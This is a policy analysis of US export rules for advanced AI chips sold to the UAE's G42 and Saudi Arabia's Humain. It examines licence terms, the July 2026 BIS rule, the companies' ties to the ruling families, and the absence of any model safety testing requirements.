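# US AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia: the terms of access and the recipients' governance record

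## The companies, the chips and the agreements

Since May 2025 the United States has allowed the sale of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The main buyers are two companies close to the ruling families: G42 in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia. They are intended for data centres on a scale that few countries outside the United States have attempted, which American cloud companies and the Gulf companies would share.

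Supporters of export controls often argue that the United States should keep frontier AI compute, the large stocks of advanced chips needed to train or run the most capable models, among allied states. They expect those allies to govern frontier AI more safely than other states would. The United States has now extended this access to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both autocracies with commercial and technological ties to China.

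### Chips and licences

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, to improve the model's output. The arithmetic is simple, but ordinary processors are far too slow for the amount required. AI chips carry out many thousands of operations at once, and developers link tens of thousands of these chips to train a single model for weeks or months. Answering users' requests afterwards takes the same kind of chip. A company with money and engineers but few such chips can adapt other developers' models, though it will struggle to build a frontier model of its own. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis published by the American law and policy site Just Security, argues that the best Nvidia chips could let G42 or Humain train frontier models themselves.

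The chip in most of the Gulf deals is the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, notes in the memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a chip is the most advanced available for only a short time before the next generation appears, so a slow approval reduces the value of the purchase. Data centre builders usually give the size of a site in electrical power, because power is often harder to get than land or buildings. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

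The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides which of these chips may go abroad, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. To export the most powerful chips, a seller may need an export licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular sale. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as who may use the chips and what the buyer must report. After the first shipment, the controls still cover re-export to another country and transfer to another user in the same country. Passing chips to a user or country without permission is called diversion.

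The licence requirement for the top chips formally applies worldwide, but according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces it only for listed groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one group of more tightly restricted countries, wherever those companies operate. BIS long enforced the requirement for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 it allowed named Emirati recipients to receive the chips without a licence for each sale, but did not change the terms for Saudi Arabia.

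That difference matters because BIS has set its conditions for Gulf buyers through their licences. If a sale needs no licence, BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. BIS can also change how it judges applications without exempting sales from licensing, as it did for certain semiconductors in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### Who owns and runs the recipients

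Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (Emirati sources often write Tahnoon) controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is chairman of G42's board, the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, the other participants in the board's year-end meeting for 2025 included Peng Xiao, the group's chief executive; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42.

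Just Security calls G42 state-run, but the July 2026 rule lists it by name, separately from the Emirati government agencies. The rule's approval of those agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations. G42's legal label matters little for judging governance, because the official responsible for the UAE's national security also chairs the company.

Core42, G42's cloud company, rents out computing time. Remote access matters most in this part of the group because a customer in another country can use a chip over a network without the chip being moved. BIS lists Core42 separately from G42, and the approval of both companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

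The third Emirati company, MGX, invests in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI developers. According to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council announced MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. The Edge Malaysia, citing anonymous sources, reported that new capital from the Abu Dhabi government would fund its first deals. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun led the company's first board meeting. MGX is mainly an investor, but it may also receive chips, as BIS has announced that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

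Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs the council, so he leads the company that buys the chips, the fund that invests in AI and the body responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Any Emirati regulator that wanted to restrain G42 would be acting against a company chaired by one of the most powerful officials in the state.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs the fund.

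### The agreements of May 2025

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. On 13 May, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. This removed a planned limit on imports, but earlier rules still required a licence for every sale of these chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

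Two days later Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi under a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and operate with several American companies. The location appeals partly because nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for AI services to respond quickly. The UAE committed to stringent measures against diversion. The two governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which data centre operators establish who their customers are, who owns them and what they run. The announcement reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. These security conditions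 cover who gets the chips and computing time, but not what permitted users may build with them.

Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster within the campus, was announced a week after the campus as its first large tenant. According to the official launch text, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the networking. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. In the launch text, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that the cluster would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced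 AI models. Reserving the capacity for American cloud companies therefore determines who runs the machines, but does not prevent the Emirati state from being one of those companies' largest customers.

The Saudi announcements of the same month were mostly contracts between companies. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nvidia was to ship Humain 18,000 GB300 chips and several hundred thousand more processors over five years. It also reports that Humain would invest jointly with AMD and with Amazon.

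Supporters of the sales have mostly cited competition with China. Soliman argues that the United States must build up more total computing power than China through partnerships overseas, and that the Gulf has become the main place for this expansion. DeepLearning.AI's article reports a related worry that buyers Washington turns away will go to Chinese chipmakers. When the Commerce Department later approved shipments to both companies, it cited "continued American AI dominance". Even if these arguments are right, whether either state will govern frontier AI safely is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

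### Announced, authorised, delivered, switched on

Many of the very large chip numbers quoted in reports on the Gulf projects are amounts that companies hoped to buy. G42 sought 100,000 chips a year in early discussions, according to Just Security, and Humain announced 600,000 over three years in a press release. On 19 November 2025, six months after Trump's visit, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised far less. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved the purchase of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for each company. The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit is on computing power, so a company could buy a different number of other chips.

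The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not spell out. Soliman, who favours the sales, called this a vague mandate and urged the department to publish the requirements. Just Security reports that, before authorising anything, the department also pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The same analysis notes that the approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families (Steve Witkoff is Trump's Middle East envoy). This timing makes the approvals weaker evidence that American officials had examined G42 and found it trustworthy, though it does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals.

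Deliveries are harder to count. Just Security found that G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size before the July 2026 rule, while Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. G42's ceiling has since been removed, and Just Security estimates that Emirati companies such as G42 are now allowed to buy millions of chips, though this gives little indication of how many they will order, pay for and install.

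Comparing chip numbers with data-centre capacity requires a conversion rate, and the sources use different ones. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a data centre of roughly 100 MW, or 350 chips per megawatt. Soliman's figure is about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 500 per megawatt. The rates may differ because of how much cooling and other equipment each includes. Every range in the table below is calculated from these two rates.

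| Item | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised for each company, November 2025 | 35,000 | 70–100 MW |
| Sought by G42, per year | 100,000 | 200–290 MW |
| Announced by Humain, over three years | 600,000 | 1,200–1,700 MW |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 70,000–100,000 | 200 MW |
| Stargate UAE when complete | 350,000–500,000 | 1,000 MW |
| Abu Dhabi campus when complete | 1.75–2.5 million | 5,000 MW |

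The chips authorised for G42 in 2025 would fill between a third and a half of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, and at most 2% of the whole campus. The comparison is rough because American companies can bring their own chips to the site.

The launch text of May 2025 promised the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, a fifth of the total, for 2026. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated that date in June, as did EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* in late October. On 17 November a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". With six weeks of the year left, this capacity had not yet been reported as working. According to Just Security, satellite images suggested that construction was moving forward during the war with Iran.

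The other four gigawatts of the campus are much less certain. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising them after Iranian attacks on the Gulf, and four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Work on Stargate UAE was to continue, with added protection against air attack. G42 replied that the campus was progressing as planned and its details were under continuous review. Saudi Arabia's plans are as large and no nearer completion. Humain plans more than 6 GW, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. In September the company was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors.

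Both countries also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes their plans as a huge bet on the company, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026.

### Main decisions, January 2024 to November 2026

- 22 January 2024: The Emirati president establishes the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council.
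- 11 March 2024: The council announces MGX.
- April 2024: Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42.
- September 2024: The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the rule's withdrawal.
- 15 May 2025: The American and Emirati presidents unveil the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus.
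- 22 May 2025: G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco launch Stargate UAE.
- 19 November 2025: The Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues new guidance on the worldwide licence requirement for top chips.
- 10 July 2026: BIS gives the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies licence-free access in the UAE.
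- 11 September 2026: Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for the campus.
- 22 October 2026: The National reports that Humain will add 84 MW of Nvidia computing capacity, 50 MW of it for an unnamed American customer.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department has finalised an AI export rule, as Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reports.

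## What a recipient should have to show

G42 or Humain could honour every term of the May 2025 agreements on who may use the chips and still run a surveillance system for the state or train a model that helps people build weapons.

The US government has named both kinds of danger as reasons for controlling the chips. The preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites a US intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. A condition against smuggling helps prevent these harms only when the danger comes from someone who was not meant to have the chips.

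### Security, safety and accountability

Debates about the Gulf sales often merge questions of security, safety and accountability. Security is about whether chips, computing time and model weights stay with permitted users. Safety is about whether the people who train or run the models test them for severe harms, act on the results and report incidents. Accountability is about whether anyone can check or punish misuse by the company or by the state behind it.

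A recipient can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi is secure, with guards, screened staff and a complete record of every chip. A permitted customer could still train a model there and release it without testing, and the model could give novices usable instructions for making a pathogen. A different developer might test its model thoroughly and then lose the weights to a thief, who could retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Security and safety might also both be in order while a state agency, as a lawful customer, uses an ordinary, well-tested model to sort through dissidents' messages. Only a court, regulator, journalist or foreign licensing authority with the power to find out and act could do anything about that.

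The questions of security, safety and accountability overlap. Poor security is evidence against safety, because stolen weights undo a developer's safety work, but good security is not evidence that a developer is safe. Accountability supports both, because a company's own account of its security or testing is weak evidence if nobody can check it.

Soliman calls Saudi Arabia and the UAE trusted hubs and wants all trusted partners to follow the same standards. The standards he lists are physical site security, cybersecurity and the prevention of leaks to restricted countries, so a partner could qualify as trusted without ever testing a model.

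### Five tests for a safeguard

A safeguard can be a clause in a regulation, a letter to one company, a contract, a policy on a website or a phrase in a press release. The same five tests apply to all of them.

1. **Is it public?** Operators have good reason to keep guard rotas secret. That reason does not extend to the existence and subject of a requirement, and without those an outsider cannot judge it at all.
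2. **Does it bind?** A promise binds if someone other than the promisor can enforce it. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient.
3. **Who verifies it?** The weakest answer is the recipient itself. An independent assessor is better, and best of all is an assessor backed by government inspectors who can enter the site.
4. **What follows a breach?** The penalty has to hurt, and the government that holds it has to be willing to use it. Withholding future chips is a weaker threat once a recipient has most of the chips it wants.
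5. **Does it cover safety as well as security?** Many detailed and well-enforced safeguards do not.

### One requirement put through the tests

In October 2024 BIS created a programme for trusted data centres abroad that let approved operators receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) required applicants to provide a list of current and potential customers, an account of any dealings with sanctioned parties, and plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access. BIS expected about ten applications, and officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each one. The host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely. Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year and admit American officials for on-site reviews, and BIS could suspend or revoke their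 status.

The programme's general rules were public, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set each operator's own conditions by letter. Three months later, the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set out far more in the published text, in nineteen numbered paragraphs of requirements, although BIS could still add others for operators from outside a list of favoured countries.

Paragraph 14, on the security of chips and data, is a good example because it is about as strict as published conditions have been. Data centres had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the top level of the US federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. The details were public, including a ban on windows in server areas and a 15-minute response time for intrusion alarms.

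The paragraph was also binding on paper, since an operator had to certify that it would comply before it could receive chips under the programme, but BIS never enforced it. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to comply, and the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal eight months before that date. The law firm Covington reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule while it remained in the regulations. BIS formally rescinded most of it a year and a half after the announcement, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), in the same rule that introduced a licence requirement for some remote access. A condition can therefore be public, detailed and legally in force but have no effect, if the government that wrote it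 decides not to enforce it.

The verification requirements were strong. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year and make the result available to BIS. The assessor needed accreditation from the FedRAMP office and had to have previously certified a cloud provider at the High level. BIS could also audit records and facilities.

An operator in breach could lose its chip allocations, its export licences and its status in one country or worldwide, and could face other penalties under American law. These penalties affect future shipments more than chips already installed. Paragraph 14 also required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. Revoking the operator's status would be a poor remedy for a seizure, because a government that had seized a data centre would hardly care about the operator's export status.

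The paragraph fails the test of scope because it protected chips and weights but did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Nor did any of the other eighteen paragraphs. An operator had to report a chip stolen in transit within 30 days, but did not have to report that a model had helped someone carry out an attack. The rule did bar operators from training the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries without BIS's permission. This limited where a dangerous new model might appear, though operators could still run finished models for customers. The last lines of the requirements exempted the intentional publication of weights, so a developer that had to keep its weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them could still post the same weights on the internet.

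The rule did more on accountability. An operator needed a record of respecting human rights, or at least a credible plan to do so, and was responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection. But BIS weakened another useful check. The 2024 programme had required operators to describe, twice a year, how they and their customers were using the computing power, which was the closest either version came to requiring operators to report what people were building. The 2025 version of that report covered only the chips in stock, their delivery dates and, for operators approved in a single country, the names of customers.

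### What a Chinese buyer has to promise

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published conditions for selling advanced chips to buyers in China, whom Washington trusts much less than those in the Gulf. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such sales. It now decides case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the exporter certifies that the conditions are met.

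Several licence conditions concern the buyer. It must describe its know-your-customer checks and physical security, and must keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Other conditions protect American customers. The exports may not delay American orders, and their total computing power may not exceed half that of the same product the seller has shipped for use in the United States.

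The rule also requires independent testing in an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory samples each batch only to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and nobody tests the models that the buyer later trains, so this is not a safety condition. The rule is public and binds the exporter, who needs the certification to avoid the old presumption of denial. It verifies the buyer less thoroughly than the Diffusion Rule did, since much of the evidence comes from the buyer through the exporter, although BIS promises to check relevant parts routinely. The rule fails on scope in the same way as paragraph 14.

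Even so, it makes the secrecy of the Gulf terms hard to defend. Anyone can look up what a Chinese buyer of H200 chips must promise. When the Commerce Department authorised the more advanced GB300s for G42 and Humain, it did not list its requirements. They may be stricter than those for Chinese buyers, but outsiders cannot know. Soliman wants them published for a commercial reason: chipmakers and data centre operators need to know the rules before they invest.

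### What a safety condition would contain

AI developers' own safety policies offer a model for a safety condition, which export rules do not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies, including G42. Most follow the same sequence. The company names the dangers it will watch for, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It sets a capability threshold for each, such as Anthropic's for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models at stated times, and when a model approaches a threshold, it has to protect the weights better and restrict what users can do.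 If those protections are not ready, it stops developing or deploying the model.

The frameworks differ most on the commitments that would burden a company. All twelve contain measures to limit misuse of a deployed model, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that commitment, a company can pass its own tests by making little effort to find out what the model can do.

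These frameworks are public and cover safety, so they are already broader in scope than the export rules. They are less binding, because each company writes its own and all twelve allow for later changes. Legislation can make such commitments binding. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR covers alongside the company frameworks, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

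BIS could write similar terms into an export licence. The recipient would need a published framework before anyone used the chips to train a model above a certain size. An assessor acceptable to BIS would test the finished model against the thresholds, and no one could release it until the safeguards were in place. The recipient would also have to report the test results and any serious incident within a fixed number of days. BIS would probably have to borrow the expertise, but it had already designed the same structure for its requirements on guards and server rooms.

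Such a condition would have to apply to the right company. At Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, the developer that trains or deploys a model would be responsible for testing it, and G42 would be responsible mainly for the security of the site. Where G42 or Humain trains its own models, it would have to be responsible for both testing and security.

### Does the United States meet the standard?

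If Washington made a binding national safety regime a condition of access to frontier AI compute, an Emirati official could fairly object that the United States would struggle to meet that condition itself. The American legal requirement in METR's comparison is a state law. The federal control on the weights of advanced models, which BIS removed in November 2026, governed their export, not their testing.

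The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has accepted a version of this argument. Its AI Diffusion Rule let approved operators run AI models for customers, and BIS wrote into the rule that this would change only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States. But BIS did not apply the same principle throughout the rule, which required a good deal from foreign operators on ownership, staff and human rights.

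How much the objection proves depends on whether the standard is absolute (a recipient must govern frontier AI well enough, whatever anyone else does) or comparative (it must govern frontier AI better than some alternative). The case for keeping chips among allies is comparative, because its supporters expect allied states to be safer than the states left out. American failings count against the United States on the absolute standard, but they don't show that the UAE or Saudi Arabia is safer than China.

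The supporters still have to make that comparison, and they need evidence about more than security to do it. The controls exist largely to keep computing power from Chinese users, so almost any cooperative state will look better than China on security. It is far less obvious which state is better on safety and accountability, and judging that requires evidence about how each state treats dangerous models and its own abuses of power.

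The United States is a relevant alternative too. BIS's conditions for China assume that chips are scarce enough for exports to delay American orders. If so, some of the chips that go to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could have gone to Texas. An American company may follow the same safety framework in either place, but the host state would differ, as would the courts, regulators and press that could expose misuse. The lack of a federal testing law therefore weakens the case for the United States much more on safety than on accountability.

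A comparative standard can also be very low, since a recipient might govern AI better than every excluded state and still govern it badly. Deciding which conditions to attach to the chips therefore requires an absolute standard. The lack of a federal law for AI developers in the United States is a reason to put the same safety conditions on Microsoft or OpenAI in Abu Dhabi as on G42. BIS could do that without waiting for Congress.

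## US export rules for the UAE

In November 2025 G42 could buy a fixed number of advanced chips, on conditions that the US government set but did not publish. By July 2026 it could buy any number without a licence, and the published rule itself attached no security conditions to the purchases. Saudi buyers still need licences.

### The licences of November 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each. After reaching that limit, a buyer such as G42 would have had to apply again, and BIS could have checked how it had handled the chips before allowing more.

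The department gave no details of the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for both companies beyond saying that BIS was "engaging with the companies" and would monitor compliance. It is unclear from this wording whether officials had settled the terms before approving the sales.

Just Security reports that the licences limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes the precautions G42 cited while awaiting approval. The company screened customers, workers and visitors, and barred Chinese nationals from working at its data centres. It also monitored activity inside them closely enough to notice when a customer might be training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

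Of the precautions, monitoring for very large training runs comes closest to a safety condition, because people have to know a model exists before they can ask how its developer tested it. But G42 would do this monitoring itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS required it, because BIS kept its terms secret.

After a meeting with Emirati officials on 26 March 2026, the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It also acknowledged G42's progress on its "Regulated Technology Environment", which was already operating.

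Soliman expected the November approvals to provide the legal mechanism for a massive expansion of computing power in both Gulf countries. BIS replaced that mechanism for the UAE less than eight months later.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups, which help determine which licence exceptions exporters can use. A licence exception is a standing permission to export controlled goods without applying for a licence if the exporter meets set conditions. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology, so exporters could not use many exceptions for goods in those categories. For example, BIS explained in the Federal Register that an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to send a drone subject to missile controls to an Emirati trade fair.

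On 10 July BIS removed the UAE from both groups and added it to Country Group A:5, which includes close allies such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The main benefit of A:5 is an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military items, some satellites, and civilian goods with military uses. The change also ended restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

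The UAE is an unusual member of this group because it belongs to none of the four international regimes through which governments coordinate export controls, as the Squire Patton Boggs law firm alert *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes. BIS therefore restricted STA in the UAE to recipients it had approved.

BIS also kept the licence requirement for chips sold to the UAE. It does not enforce this requirement for other countries in A:5, so moving the UAE into that group would otherwise have opened chip sales to almost any company there. A seller needs a licence unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are approved entities, meaning recipients in the UAE that BIS lists in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

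| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | STA | End of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | No licence | Yes | None set |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None set |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No | Not approved |
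| All others | Licence | No | Not approved |

The rule doesn't limit how many chips an approved entity can buy. It also requires less paperwork for the most powerful chips than for military goods. An exporter using the STA licence exception must keep records and meet its other conditions, but Covington explains that chips can go to an approved entity without a licence or a licence exception.

The rule also appears to have made Emirati government agencies eligible for an exception covering cybersecurity exports, a change BIS did not highlight. Squire Patton Boggs describes this category as including intrusion software and network surveillance tools. Covington reads the rule the same way but notes that only certain items qualify. This matters for accountability because the same rule makes it easier for the state to acquire both computing power and tools for monitoring people's communications.

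Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must notify the applicant within another five days. The Defense and Energy departments, which helped review applicants under the 2024 programme for trusted data centres, have no stated role. BIS promises to consider the compliance capabilities and track record of companies that want STA, but sets out no such criteria for companies that want only chips.

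MGX is not on the list. BIS said it intends to look favourably on MGX's licence applications, which it did not say about any other company in the rule, but this does not guarantee approval.

### The April 2027 deadline

Only G42 and Core42 have an approval that expires, and it does so 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS wrote in the preamble that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply for approval in the same way as other companies. The note in the supplement that sets the expiry date does not mention ownership.

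BIS did not define "US company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company with its headquarters in the United States. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If G42 sold most of its shares to Americans but kept its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman, it could count as a US company by ownership but not by headquarters.

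BIS can extend the approval past the deadline by notice. If it does not, the companies can apply again and expect a decision within 30 days. Expiry would stop new licence-free deliveries to G42, but the note does not require the company to give up chips it already has.

Stargate UAE might continue to receive chips without licences. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate the cluster, have their own approvals with no end date. If they received the chips and were the only end users, G42's status would not matter. US officials could use the deadline to demand safety or security commitments from G42, but they are not obliged to.

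### Four shipments

Suppose four buyers each order 10,000 GB300 chips for delivery in Abu Dhabi in January 2027, and nobody connected with China is involved.

If G42 buys chips for its own use, Nvidia can ship any number of them without a licence or a BIS review. If G42 later wants to transfer 2,000 of the chips to an Emirati bank that is not on the list, it needs a licence.

A local Microsoft subsidiary can also receive the chips without a licence, and it does not need its own entry because BIS approved Microsoft together with its subsidiaries. The subsidiary can use STA to import equipment for the building, such as thermal security cameras. The same order would still not need a licence in May 2027, when G42 might need one.

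MGX needs a licence. BIS expects to approve it, but the application would let officials ask what the chips are for and attach conditions. BIS therefore has more legal control over an order from MGX than over one from G42. This control may be easy to avoid, because the exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips. If MGX paid for them but G42 received them and was the only end user, the wording of the rule suggests that no licence would be needed.

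A state-owned oil company also needs a licence, and BIS has not promised it favourable treatment. The approval for government agencies does not cover the company, even if it is a contractor for one of them. The company could apply to join the list. It could not avoid the licence requirement by having a ministry order the chips for it, because it would still be an end user.

Chinese involvement could change all four answers. Part 744 of the regulations restricts exports based on who will use the goods and for what, and being listed in Supplement No. 8 does not override it. Covington explains that sellers still need a licence if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. They may also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that a buyer will use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese party and that the model will serve military intelligence or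 weapons of mass destruction.

The control on training depends heavily on what the seller can know in advance. A chipmaker that supplies G42 in January may have no reason to know which customers will rent the chips in June. A Chinese company that wants to train an ordinary commercial model may fall outside the control. In November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for some remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes this as part of the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang, the former Nvidia chief.

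### The five tests

The July rule is more public than the November licences, because anyone can read the list of approved entities and see who still needs a licence. The UAE's promises in return are much less clear. BIS based the chip exemption on the framework the two governments agreed in May 2025. In an August 2026 letter, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

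The rule binds sellers, who break the law if they ship chips without a licence to a company that needs one. It places few obligations on the approved entities beyond the general export controls. BIS did not require G42 to submit a security plan, list its customers or report what it does with the chips. BIS could have ended individual licences and still kept the reporting and inspection duties of its 2024 programme for trusted data centres.

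BIS relies on its own staff and the Emirati authorities to verify compliance. Its export control officer in the UAE helps to monitor trade in sensitive American technology and can investigate suspicious shipments. But the rule does not require an outside assessor, regular inspections or a count of the chips in each data centre. These checks would be weak if the Abu Dhabi campus ever held two million chips.

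BIS could respond to a breach by removing the company from the list. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the arrangement is purely administrative, so the United States could revise it quickly. The threat of removal would weaken as deliveries continue. Removing Emirati government agencies would be harder, because it would cause a public dispute with a military partner.

The rule contains no safety condition. BIS does not require any approved entity, including OpenAI, Microsoft and G42, to test its models for dangerous capabilities, publish a frontier safety framework or report a serious incident. BIS also did not repeat the 2024 programme's requirement for a safety assurance from the host government. The controls in Part 744 restrict some dangerous uses but do not require anyone to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

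### Did Washington give up oversight?

The most detailed criticism, published in Just Security, is that the administration gave away control over computing power and got little for it. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments, and it offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. G42 can now receive chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department imposed on earlier shipments. The American government also has less information about what happens in Emirati data centres and less legal power to intervene, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

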